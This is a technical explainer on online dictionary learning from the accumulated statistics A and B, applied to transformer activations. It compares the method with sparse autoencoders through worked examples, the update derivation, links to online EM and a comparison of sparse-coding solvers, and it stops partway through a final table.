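# Online dictionary learning from accumulated statistics, applied to transformer activations

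## Dictionary learning on transformer activations: the problem and the two approaches

Dictionary learning methods learn a list of directions from a set of vectors and describe each vector as a sum of a few of those directions. The list is called the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. Engineers first used these methods on images and sound, for example to remove noise from photographs. In recent years, researchers have applied them to the internal states of language models, hoping that individual atoms will match concepts people can recognise.

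*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) gives the full account of online dictionary learning, which first appeared in a shorter conference paper in 2009. The method processes the data one vector at a time, or in small batches, and summarizes everything it has processed in two matrices. Most dictionary learning work on language models instead uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns its dictionary by gradient descent. The two methods address nearly the same mathematical problem.

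### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation, and d is its width. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304. An example from the Stanford AI Lab shows why people want to interpret these numbers. A user asks a model about Java, which could be the programming language or the Indonesian island. The activations presumably differ between the two meanings, but a person can't tell from 2,304 raw numbers which meaning the model is using.

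Researchers collect activations mainly from the hidden layer of an MLP block and from the residual stream. The MLP block is the part of a transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and the coordinates of its hidden layer are called neurons. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Activations would be easiest to interpret if each coordinate represented one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for such coordinates in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They found, among others, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect one concept per coordinate in the residual stream, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in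 *Toy Models of Superposition*, class as having no privileged basis. One can apply an invertible linear map to its vectors, undo the map in the weights that read them, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. They assume that a network represents each feature (roughly, a property of the input such as "this text is in French") by a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a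 little of the others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two features with overlapping directions seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said they did not know how much of this applies to real networks.

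A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Its definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. If the features were only rotated, d directions would be enough for d-dimensional activations, and older techniques such as principal component analysis or independent component analysis return up to d directions. Recovering more features than dimensions requires a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions.

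Researchers now dispute whether neurons mix concepts as much as assumed above. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both findings are about MLP neurons, so they weaken the case for learning a dictionary there. They weaken it less for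 the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

### The objective

The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and K columns, called atoms. For an activation x, the aim is to find a code α, a vector of K coefficients with only s nonzero, such that Dα is close to x. In the largest published dictionaries, K is very large and s is small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active on a token.

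When K exceeds d and the atoms span the space, infinitely many codes rebuild x exactly. Something has to choose among them, and here that is sparsity. Mairal and colleagues define the loss of a dictionary on one activation as

ℓ(x, D) = min over α of ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ sets the price of using them. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second pushes most coefficients to exactly zero.

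In a small example with d = 2 and K = 3, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6). x equals twice the third atom, and it also equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The coefficients sum to 2 in the first code and 2.8 in the second, so the one-atom code has the smaller penalty. With λ = 0.1, the best code overall is 1.9 times the third atom, with a loss of 0.195, while the best code using only the first two atoms has a loss of 0.27. The coefficient is 1.9 rather than 2 because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients it doesn't set to zero, a known side effect of this kind of penalty.

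The dictionary learning problem is then to choose D to minimize the average of ℓ(xᵢ, D) over the activations x₁, …, xₙ, with every atom of length at most one. Without this limit, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero without making the coefficients any sparser.

This objective is not convex in D and the codes jointly, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one, but it is convex in either one when the other is fixed. No formula converts a value of λ into s, the number of active atoms, so in practice one tries values until s looks right. Some methods avoid this by capping the number of active atoms at s and minimising the reconstruction error under that cap. Finding the best code for one activation and a fixed dictionary is then NP-hard, meaning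 no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so practical methods compute a good approximation.

A low loss does not show that the atoms are the model's own features. The objective assumes that each feature is a single direction scaled by a number, and some features may not fit that description. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and others showing that language models represent days of the week and months as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. A dictionary fitted to a circle will still return atoms. Shi and colleagues therefore treat atoms as candidate features, and want separate evidence before anyone identifies an atom with a feature.

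### Gradient descent or alternation

An SAE computes the code in a single pass. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, in the notation above,

α = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), and the reconstruction is Dα + b

where W is a K-by-d matrix, b and c are vectors of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder, whose matrix D is the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together by gradient descent (with Adam, a standard optimiser) to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus an ℓ₁ penalty on α. Templeton and colleagues later multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, which closes the same loophole as the limit on length in the classical objective.

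An SAE differs from classical dictionary learning mainly in having an encoder. In the classical objective, the code is the solution of a minimisation determined by x and D, so nothing besides D has to be learned. An SAE also learns a second large matrix, W, which it uses to compute an approximate code with one multiplication and one threshold. For a given dictionary and loss function, solving for the code gives a loss no higher than the encoder's, but the encoder takes much less computation, which matters a great deal with billions of activations. A smaller difference is that ReLU codes are never negative, whereas the classical objective allows coefficients of either sign.

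Classical methods alternate between two steps, each easier than the full problem. They hold D fixed and compute codes for the data, then hold the codes (or at least the choice of active atoms) fixed and improve D. Olshausen and Field (1997), Engan et al. (1999), Aharon et al. (2006) and Lee et al. (2007) all published algorithms of this general type, which differ mainly in how they update D. The method of optimal directions, from Engan et al., recomputes the whole dictionary at once. K-SVD, from Aharon et al., updates the atoms one by one. For each atom, it takes the data vectors that use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to replace the atom with the direction that best fits what remains.

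Both updates require a lot of computation. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), an early paper on training autoencoders as a substitute for sparse coding, criticizes the first method for needing a matrix inversion at every step and the second for needing an SVD for every atom. Mairal and colleagues objected instead that all these algorithms are batch procedures, which go over the whole training set at each iteration. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activations of width 512. At four bytes a number, that is about 16 terabytes, and a batch method would have to read all of it, or run the language model again to regenerate it, at every iteration.

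The online method needs each activation only once. It draws an activation, computes its code with the current dictionary, adds the result to two running sums, uses the sums to update the dictionary, and discards the activation. The code matrix A records which atoms are active together and how strongly, and the cross matrix B sums the products of the activations and their codes. Together they hold all the information about past activations that the dictionary update uses, and their size does not depend on how many activations have been processed.

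Mairal and colleagues also had a statistical reason for working this way. The dictionary should do well on the distribution the data come from, and the training set is only a sample of it, so optimizing the dictionary to high precision on that sample is partly wasted effort. An existing alternative was to solve for the code of one data vector, then take a small gradient step on D. Mairal and colleagues found that this could compete with batch methods on large data sets if the step size was tuned carefully for each one. Their own update has no step size to choose, and in their experiments on natural images it was significantly faster than earlier approaches on both small and large data sets.

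Online dictionary learning was designed for problems that are small by present standards. A typical problem had d = 100, K = 200, about ten active atoms per image patch and at least 100,000 patches, though the method was also meant to handle several million.

### Scale as the reason for choosing autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before they settled on the SAE, which they call a weak dictionary learning algorithm. They chose it because it scales readily to very large data sets, which they thought necessary for a model trained on a large and varied body of text. They also worried that iterative methods are so strong that they might recover features the network itself cannot use.

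The concern about scaling was reasonable in 2023. They had found that training on more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, in their subjective judgement. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) also cites a theoretical lower bound by Jung and others, under which the number of samples needed to identify a dictionary grows with the square of the number of atoms, K, assuming Gaussian coefficients and noise. Existing implementations of K-SVD had only handled data sets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

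This argument is now somewhat weaker. Valentin and colleagues rebuilt K-SVD to run in parallel and in batches, and applied it to millions of activations with thousands of dimensions. According to the Stanford AI Lab, their version ran in 8 minutes, while a naive implementation would take an extrapolated 30 days or more. Millions of activations is still far fewer than 8 billion, but K-SVD no longer looks inherently unable to reach that scale.

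The argument was always weaker against the online method, at least on the amount of data, because that method was designed for streams and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of activations. The problem is the number of atoms, K, because the matrix A has K rows and K columns. A has 40,000 entries for an image dictionary of 200 atoms, but would have more than 10¹⁵ for the 34 million atoms of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE.

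## Updating the dictionary from two running matrices

Both matrices start at zero, and the dictionary starts from a reasonable guess, such as a few activations taken from the stream. Mairal and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Draw an activation x.
2. Compute its code α with the current dictionary, by minimising ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ over α.
3. Add αα^T to A and xα^T to B, then discard x and α.
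4. Update D using only A, B and the current D.

Several algorithms can do step 2, and a later section compares them.

The product αα^T in step 3 is a K-by-K matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of atom i times the coefficient of atom j. The entry is zero unless both atoms are active. The diagonal entry A[j,j] is the sum of atom j's squared coefficients over all past activations, so it is large for an atom that is often or strongly active. Column j of B, written b_j, is the sum of all past activations, each multiplied by its coefficient for atom j.

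### The surrogate

After t activations, one would like to choose the dictionary with the lowest average loss on all of them:

f_t(D) = (1/t) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, D)

Each ℓ(xᵢ, D) contains a minimum over codes, so evaluating f_t at a new dictionary means solving for all t codes again, and that requires all t activations. The online method avoids this by keeping each code as it was when the activation arrived. It minimises

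f̂_t(D) = (1/t) Σ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ )

where αᵢ is the code computed at step i with the dictionary of that time. This function is the surrogate.

With the codes fixed, the surrogate is quadratic in D, and one can compute it without the individual activations. Expanding the squared error for one activation gives

½‖x − Dα‖² = ½‖x‖² − x^T Dα + ½ α^T D^T Dα

The trace of a square matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. It lets one move the codes to the end of each product: x^T Dα equals Tr(D^T xα^T), and α^T D^T Dα equals Tr(D^T D αα^T). Summing over all t activations turns the xα^T terms into B and the αα^T terms into A:

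t · f̂_t(D) = ½ Tr(D^T D A) − Tr(D^T B) + constant

The constant, ½Σ‖xᵢ‖² + λΣ‖αᵢ‖₁, doesn't contain D, so it doesn't affect which dictionary is best. Two streams that produce the same A and B therefore lead to the same dictionary update, even if their lengths differ. In this sense, A and B are sufficient statistics.

The surrogate can't be lower than the true average loss, because ℓ(xᵢ, D) is the smallest value that any code for xᵢ can achieve with D, and the stored code αᵢ is just one of those codes. An activation's term in the surrogate equals its true loss when αᵢ is a best code for D, as it is for the newest activation at the dictionary that produced its code. Older codes came from older dictionaries, so their terms are usually somewhat too high.

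Mairal (2013), in *Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms for Large-Scale Optimization*, later built a general family of algorithms on this idea. At each step, the algorithm replaces the loss on a new data point with a simpler function that lies on or above it and touches it at the current parameters. It then averages this function with the earlier ones and minimises the average. He notes that the scheme is practical only when a small number of variables can describe the average; in dictionary learning, these are A and B.

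When an upper bound equals the true loss at the current dictionary, any update that lowers the bound also lowers the loss. The online surrogate is generally above the true average loss at the current dictionary because of its old terms, so a single update can lower the surrogate while raising the loss. The convergence proof, in its own section below, shows that this gap vanishes in the long run.

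### Updating one atom at a time

Step 4 minimises ½ Tr(D^T D A) − Tr(D^T B) over dictionaries whose atoms have length at most one. Mairal and colleagues do this by changing one atom and holding the others fixed. Write d_j for atom j and a_j for column j of A. The terms that contain d_j are

½ A[j,j] ‖d_j‖² + d_j · Σ A[i,j] dᵢ − d_j · b_j

with the sum over all the other atoms i. The gradient with respect to d_j is A[j,j] d_j + Σ A[i,j] dᵢ − b_j, which is the same as D a_j − b_j. Setting it to zero and solving for the atom gives

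u_j = (b_j − Σ A[i,j] dᵢ) / A[j,j] = (b_j − D a_j) / A[j,j] + d_j

In the first form, the numerator is the sum, over past activations, of atom j's coefficient times the residual, which is the part of the activation that the other atoms don't reconstruct. Dividing by the sum of squared coefficients makes u_j the least-squares fit of atom j to those residuals. K-SVD also fits an atom to residuals, but it updates the atom's coefficients at the same time, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out. The online method can't update the coefficients of past activations because it no longer has those activations.

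The vector u_j may be longer than one. As a function of d_j alone, the surrogate is ½ A[j,j] ‖d_j − u_j‖² plus a constant, so it rises equally fast in every direction away from u_j. The best permitted atom is therefore the point of the unit ball closest to u_j:

d_j = u_j / max(‖u_j‖, 1)

The formula shortens u_j to length one if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A[j,j] has to be positive, so an atom that has never been active can't be updated this way.

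One sweep applies this formula to atoms 1 to K in turn, using the atoms already updated in that sweep. With the codes fixed, the problem is convex and each length limit involves only one atom, so repeated sweeps converge to the minimum of the surrogate. Mairal and colleagues found that a single sweep per iteration was enough after the first few iterations.

A single sweep is usually enough for two reasons. First, the sweep has a warm start because it begins from the current dictionary. The new activation has a weight of only 1/t in the surrogate, so when t is large the surrogate barely changes and the current dictionary is already close to the new minimum. Second, sparse codes tend to concentrate A on its diagonal. If A were exactly diagonal, the atoms would not affect one another's updates and one sweep would find the exact minimum. A footnote in the original conference paper, *Online Dictionary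 Learning for Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009), gives an exception: when a group of atoms is highly correlated, large entries can fill the group's whole block of A. A single sweep should then make less progress within the group.

Lee et al. (2007) updated the dictionary with Newton's method on a dual form of the same problem. That requires inverting a K-by-K matrix at every Newton iteration, which Mairal and colleagues considered impractical for an online algorithm. The column update instead divides by just one number per atom.

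### A worked example

In this example, d = 2, K = 2 and λ = 0.5, and D starts as the identity matrix, so its atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two activations arrive, (2, 1) and (2, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, we compute both codes before updating the dictionary, as with a mini-batch of two.

When D is the identity, the best code moves each coordinate of x towards zero by λ and stops at zero. The codes are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). The matrices, written row by row, are

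A = [[4.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.25]]

B = [[6, 1], [1.5, 0.5]]

For the first atom, b₁ = (6, 1.5) and D a₁ = (4.5, 0.75). Their difference is (1.5, 0.75), and dividing by A[1,1] = 4.5 gives (0.333, 0.167). Adding the old atom gives u₁ = (1.333, 0.167), which has length 1.344, so the new first atom is (0.992, 0.124).

The second atom's update uses this new first atom. D a₂ = 0.75 × (0.992, 0.124) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.744, 0.343), and b₂ = (1, 0.5). Subtracting D a₂ from b₂ gives (0.256, 0.157), and dividing by A[2,2] = 0.25 gives (1.023, 0.628). Adding the old second atom, (0, 1), gives u₂ = (1.023, 1.628). Dividing u₂ by its length, 1.923, gives the new second atom, (0.532, 0.847).

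| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entry A[j,j] | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Length of b_j − D a_j | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| Length after dividing by A[j,j] | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Rotation of the atom | 7° | 32° |

The second atom was active only once, with a small coefficient, and it moves much further than the first. Its error term is less than a fifth as long, but its diagonal entry is 18 times smaller.

With the identity dictionary, the losses on the two activations add up to 2.125. The surrogate has the same value there because both codes are optimal for that dictionary. The sweep lowers the surrogate to 2.005. The surrogate is an upper bound on the true loss, and solving for the codes again with the new dictionary gives a true total of 1.976. A second sweep with the old codes would lower the surrogate only to 2.002, and further sweeps would change it by less than 0.001. The first sweep therefore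 achieved about 98% of the reduction possible with the old codes, although the two atoms in this example are far from independent.

A rotation of 32° may seem large for a single activation. Mairal and colleagues describe slowing the first iterations by starting with A = t₀I and B = t₀D₀ instead of zero, where I is the identity matrix, D₀ is the initial dictionary and t₀ is a positive number. This adds imaginary past data that the initial dictionary fits perfectly. With t₀ = 1, the second atom in the example turns by 10° instead of 32°, while the first still turns by 6°. They found that their method generally gave good results without this change. *Online matrix factorization for Markovian data and applications to Network Dictionary Learning* (2019) instead divides by A[j,j] + 1 in the column update. In the first sweep of this example, that has the same effect as setting t₀ = 1. The two differ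 later because the added 1 only shortens each step, whereas the imaginary data keep pulling the atoms towards D₀.

### Comparison with gradient descent

The gradient of the surrogate with respect to the whole dictionary is

(1/t)(DA − B)

For a single activation, the gradient of the true loss is −(x − Dα)α^T, where α is the best code for D. This expands to Dαα^T − xα^T, which is the same expression with statistics from only one activation. Stochastic gradient descent steps against this gradient and then shortens any atom that has become too long.

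With the decoder's offset subtracted from x and the codes held fixed, the gradient of a basic SAE's reconstruction error with respect to its decoder is also DA − B, up to a constant factor, but A and B are summed over the current batch only. The basic encoder and decoder described in the previous section are still in use, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) derives a decoder gradient of this kind for a probabilistic model in which each atom is either on or off. An SAE's encoder has its own gradient, which has no counterpart in the online method.

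The first difference is that the online method uses statistics from the whole stream. Suppose an atom is active on one token in 100,000 and a batch contains 4,096 tokens. About 96% of batches contain no example of it, so its reconstruction gradient on them is zero. In the online method, a_j and b_j still contain statistics from the atom's earlier examples. When other atoms change, the next sweep refits this atom using those statistics, even if no new example has arrived.

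Adam also carries information from one batch to the next, as running averages of the gradients and their squares, but each gradient was computed with the dictionary as it stood at that batch. The expression DA − B is linear in D, with coefficients A and B, so it gives the gradient for all past activations at the current dictionary, although the codes are still out of date. Early codes come from a poor dictionary, so practical versions reduce the weight of old statistics.

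The second difference is curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the dictionary moves. The surrogate's curvature is A/t, the same for each of the d rows of D. (Mairal and colleagues print 2A/t, which is twice what the ½ in their objective gives, but the algorithm doesn't depend on this factor.) The column update can be read as a gradient step for one atom with step size 1/A[j,j], so the method needs no learning rate. An atom's steps become shorter as its squared coefficients accumulate, so often-active atoms soon settle while rarely active ones can still move a long way. The step size that Mairal and colleagues tuned for stochastic gradient descent, a/(t + b), is the same for every atom.

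In the worked example, a gradient step from the identity would change the two atoms in proportion to (1.5, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25), before any shortening. The first atom would move almost five times as far as the second, whereas in the column update the second moved over three times as far as the first. A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. The eigenvalues of A, which measure the curvature in the steepest and flattest directions, are about 4.63 and 0.12. Without the length limit, gradient descent using the gradient DA − B diverges for any step size above 2/4.63, or about 0.43. A step size of 1/4.63 removes the error in the steepest direction in one step, but takes about 26 steps to halve the error in the flattest one.

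This gets worse as the dictionary grows. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with the codes of a batch held fixed, plain gradient descent in the limit of small steps takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long to fit the slowest direction as the fastest. Here ρ_max and ρ_min are the activation probabilities of the most and least common atoms. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i, this ratio equals K, the number of atoms, which might be 10,000. Adam reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. For the same frequencies, with known codes and Adam's scaling held constant, they find that the ratio of steepest to flattest curvature is still at least the square root of K, or 100 in this example.

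Their remedy is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix of second moments, which has the same role as A. If that matrix exactly matches the batch's own second moments, every direction approaches the optimum at the same rate, even for rare atoms. The theorem assumes this exact match, but in their algorithm the two matrices generally differ. Their algorithm also computes codes in a new way, so its overall results can't be credited to the dictionary update alone.

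Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ran a more direct test. He added artificial features with known directions to activations from Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and trained SAEs to find them. He measured recovery as the average absolute cosine between each planted direction and the atom matched to it. Recovery was 0.167 with the ordinary decoder update and 0.480 when he corrected the decoder's gradient using the second moments of the codes, with an improvement in all three random seeds. This is good evidence that curvature matters on real activations, at least for features of the strength he planted. It is weaker evidence about the stored statistics, since neither Picozzi nor Vafaii and colleagues tested the online method.

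### The unconstrained solution and second-order updates

Without the limit on length, one can minimise the surrogate in a single step. Setting DA − B to zero gives

D = BA⁻¹

provided that A has an inverse. This is ordinary least squares, with the codes as inputs and the activations as outputs. A has no inverse until the stream has supplied at least K linearly independent codes, or if some atom has never been active. Adding a small positive number to the diagonal fixes both problems.

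The same formula appears in recent work on SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues use it for the optimal decoder for one batch. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses a version with the means subtracted and a constant added to the diagonal to eliminate the decoder and study the codes alone. *SplInterp* (2025) trains the decoder by solving a regularised least-squares problem instead of taking a gradient step. One of its extra terms pulls the solution towards the previous decoder, much as the imaginary data above pull it towards D₀.

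In the worked example, the atoms of BA⁻¹ are (1.333, 0) and (0, 2), which point in the same directions as the original atoms but are longer. The penalty had shrunk the coefficients from 2 to 1.5 and from 1 to 0.5, and the longer atoms compensate for this, so the old codes now rebuild both activations exactly. Scaling these atoms back to length one would return the identity matrix and leave the loss at its starting value of 2.125, so solving without the length limit and then normalising makes no progress here. The column update instead applies the limit while it minimises. It can't lengthen the atoms, so it tilts them towards each other, which recovers part of what the penalty removed and lowers the loss to 2.005.

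The formula also connects the method to second-order stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix instead of by a learning rate. Suppose that the codes came with the data and did not depend on the dictionary, and that atoms could have any length. Then D_{t−1}A_{t−1} = B_{t−1} before a new activation arrives and D_t A_t = B_t afterwards. Substituting A_t = A_{t−1} + α_tα_t^T and B_t = B_{t−1} + x_tα_t^T and rearranging gives

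D_t = D_{t−1} + (x_t − D_{t−1}α_t) α_t^T A_t⁻¹

The part before A_t⁻¹ is the ordinary gradient step for the new activation. Since A_t grows roughly in proportion to t, multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step size like 1/t and corrects for curvature. Mairal and colleagues note that a Kalman algorithm computes this sequence of updates efficiently.

Dictionary learning breaks both assumptions, since the codes depend on D and the atoms have a maximum length. Mairal and colleagues therefore present the connection as a similarity, and they say second-order gradient descent can't simply be applied here because of the length limit and the matrix inverse. A sweep of column updates gets much of the same benefit. It divides by the diagonal entries of A exactly, and accounts for the off-diagonal entries by updating the atoms one at a time.

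### The parallel with online EM

Statisticians had already used running statistics similarly in the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which fits models with unobserved variables. A standard example is a mixture model, where each observation comes from one of several groups but its group is unknown. The E-step computes the probability that each observation belongs to each group, given the current parameters. The M-step then refits the parameters, treating those probabilities as known. The original algorithm processes the whole data set before every M-step.

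Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps of EM maximise the same function, one over the distribution of the unobserved variables and the other over the parameters. One can therefore recompute the distribution for a single observation and refit the parameters immediately without lowering the function. In a mixture problem, this incremental version converged faster than standard EM.

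*Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models* (Cappé and Moulines, 2007) gives a version of EM for streams. It computes each new observation's statistics under the current parameters, mixes them into a running average, and performs the full M-step on that average. If the k-th observation has weight 1/k, the algorithm matches Neal and Hinton's method on the first pass through the data. For a mixture of Poisson distributions, the statistics for each group are its total probability weight and the weighted sum of the observations, and the M-step divides the sum by the weight to get the group's mean. The column update has the same structure, with A[j,j] as the total weight and b_j, minus the other atoms' share, as the weighted sum.

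Sparse coding thus corresponds to the E-step and the dictionary update to the M-step. The two methods also have similar advantages. Cappé and Moulines compared their online EM with an earlier one by Titterington, which takes gradient steps scaled by the inverse of an information matrix. Their method satisfies constraints on the parameters automatically and doesn't explicitly invert that matrix.

The parallel is not exact, because EM averages over all plausible values of the unobserved variables, while the online method keeps only the best code. Vafaii and colleagues' model keeps the uncertainty by giving each atom a probability r of being on. It adds r to the atom's diagonal entry, whereas treating r as an ordinary coefficient would add only r². For an atom that is on with probability 0.1, the model adds 0.1 instead of 0.01. The larger diagonal entry makes the step much shorter for an atom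 with only doubtful examples.

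## Choosing how to compute the codes

Errors in the codes from step 2 carry over into A and B, and from there into the dictionary, so the choice of solver affects accuracy as well as speed.

An atom's correlation is its inner product with the residual, x − Dα. A code α minimizes ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ if and only if every active atom has a correlation of exactly λ, or −λ if its coefficient is negative, and every inactive atom's correlation lies between −λ and λ.

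### Iterative solvers

Mairal and colleagues use the version of LARS (least-angle regression) for the ℓ₁ penalty. It starts with λ so large that the best code is zero, then lowers λ. When λ reaches the largest correlation of any atom with x, that atom becomes active. The optimal coefficients then change linearly with λ until the set of active atoms changes again, so the solver can calculate when that happens. Either another atom's correlation reaches λ, or an active coefficient returns to zero. The solver adds or drops that atom and continues down to the chosen λ. The resulting code is exact up to rounding, and the solver also produces the optimal codes for all larger values of λ.

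The small example from the first section has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.1. The atoms' correlations with x are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. As λ decreases, the third atom enters at λ = 2 and its coefficient grows as 2 − λ. No other atom enters, so LARS reaches the optimal coefficient, 1.9, in one step.

Coordinate descent updates one coefficient at a time. It computes the atom's correlation with what the other atoms leave unexplained, then moves that number towards zero by λ without crossing zero (soft thresholding). In the example, it needs 48 sweeps if it starts with the first atom. The first two atoms immediately account for nearly all of x, and because they overlap with the third, each sweep shifts only a little weight to it. Coordinate descent would finish in one sweep if it started with the third atom, but the order is arbitrary.

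Mairal and colleagues saw this slowdown on real data. Coordinate descent was very efficient when atoms had low correlation, but much slower on learned dictionaries, whose atoms are generally highly correlated. LARS was at least as fast as the soft-thresholding methods, more accurate, and needed no stopping rule. Their dictionaries were small, so the speed comparison may not hold for thousands of atoms on a GPU.

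Proximal methods update all the coefficients together. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error and then applies the soft threshold:

α ← soft(α + μD^T(x − Dα), μλ)

The step size μ must not exceed one over the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, D^T D. FISTA adds momentum to this method. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, report that it usually takes 100 to 300 iterations. A variant called LISTA learns the matrices in the update and needs 10 to 20, but each of its layers has its own K-by-K matrix. Both process a whole batch in parallel.

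Matching pursuit handles the version of the problem that caps the number of active atoms. It picks the atom most correlated with the residual, subtracts its contribution, and repeats. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which trains an SAE with this procedure as its encoder, notes that one can change the number of steps after training and that further steps keep refining the reconstruction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that choosing each atom based on what remains unexplained favours less redundant atoms.

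Matching pursuit can pick the wrong atoms because it never revises a choice. For example, suppose x is twice the first atom plus the third, or (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit picks the first atom with coefficient 2.6 instead of 2, because part of the third atom lies along the first. The residual is then (0, 0.8), so it picks the second atom and misses the third. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) refits all the chosen coefficients after each step, but it picks the same two atoms here. The ℓ₁ solvers, with a small λ, find the first and third atoms.

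### The cost of LARS on a batch

For a single activation, LARS takes O(Kds + Ks²) operations. The Kds term arises because each of roughly s steps has to work out how the correlations of all K atoms change, at a cost of Kd. These changes depend on inner products between atoms, which are the same for every activation. One can therefore compute the Gram matrix once, for K²d operations, and look the numbers up. Each activation then needs Kd operations for its initial correlations, D^T x, and Ks² for the steps. For a batch of b activations the total is

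O(K²d + b(Kd + Ks²))

The Gram matrix must be recomputed after each batch because the dictionary changes. Ignoring constant factors, precomputing it reduces the work once the batch size b exceeds about K/(s − 1). This threshold is about 22 for an image dictionary with K = 200 and s = 10, and about 420 for K = 16,384 and s = 40. With that larger dictionary on Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304) and batches of 4,096, precomputing cuts the work about sevenfold. With 34 million atoms, the threshold would be more than 100,000, and the matrix would not fit in memory anyway.

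Precomputing the Gram matrix helps FISTA less than it helps LARS. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest doing it for FISTA too, which makes each iteration one multiplication by a K-by-K matrix. That takes K² operations, while multiplying by D and then by D^T takes 2Kd, which is fewer whenever K is more than twice d. Even with the second method, 100 FISTA iterations take as much computation as 200 passes through an SAE encoder, while LARS in the Gemma example takes as much as about six. LARS loses part of this advantage on a GPU because every activation has its own active set and each step depends on the one before.

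### The SAE encoder as one proximal step

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that common SAE encoders are a single iteration of the proximal method. Start from α = 0 with μ = 1. The gradient step gives D^T x, and soft thresholding with non-negative coefficients gives

α = ReLU(D^T x − λ)

This is an SAE encoder with W = D^T and an offset of −λ. An SAE learns W and the offset instead of deriving them from D and λ, which partly compensates for stopping after one step.

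Other penalties give other encoders. The thresholding step takes the vector u produced by the gradient step and returns the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² plus the penalty on v. If the penalty is λ times the number of active atoms and v must be non-negative, the result is JumpReLU, which sets every entry below √(2λ) to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If at most s entries may be non-zero, the result is the top-k encoder, which keeps the s largest positive entries.

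The table compares the methods on x = (1.2, 1.6) from the example above. The rows marked "one step" use W = μD^T, without any learning.

| Method | Code | Loss | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | (0, 0, 1.9) | 0.195 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0, 1.9) | 0.195 | 48 sweeps |
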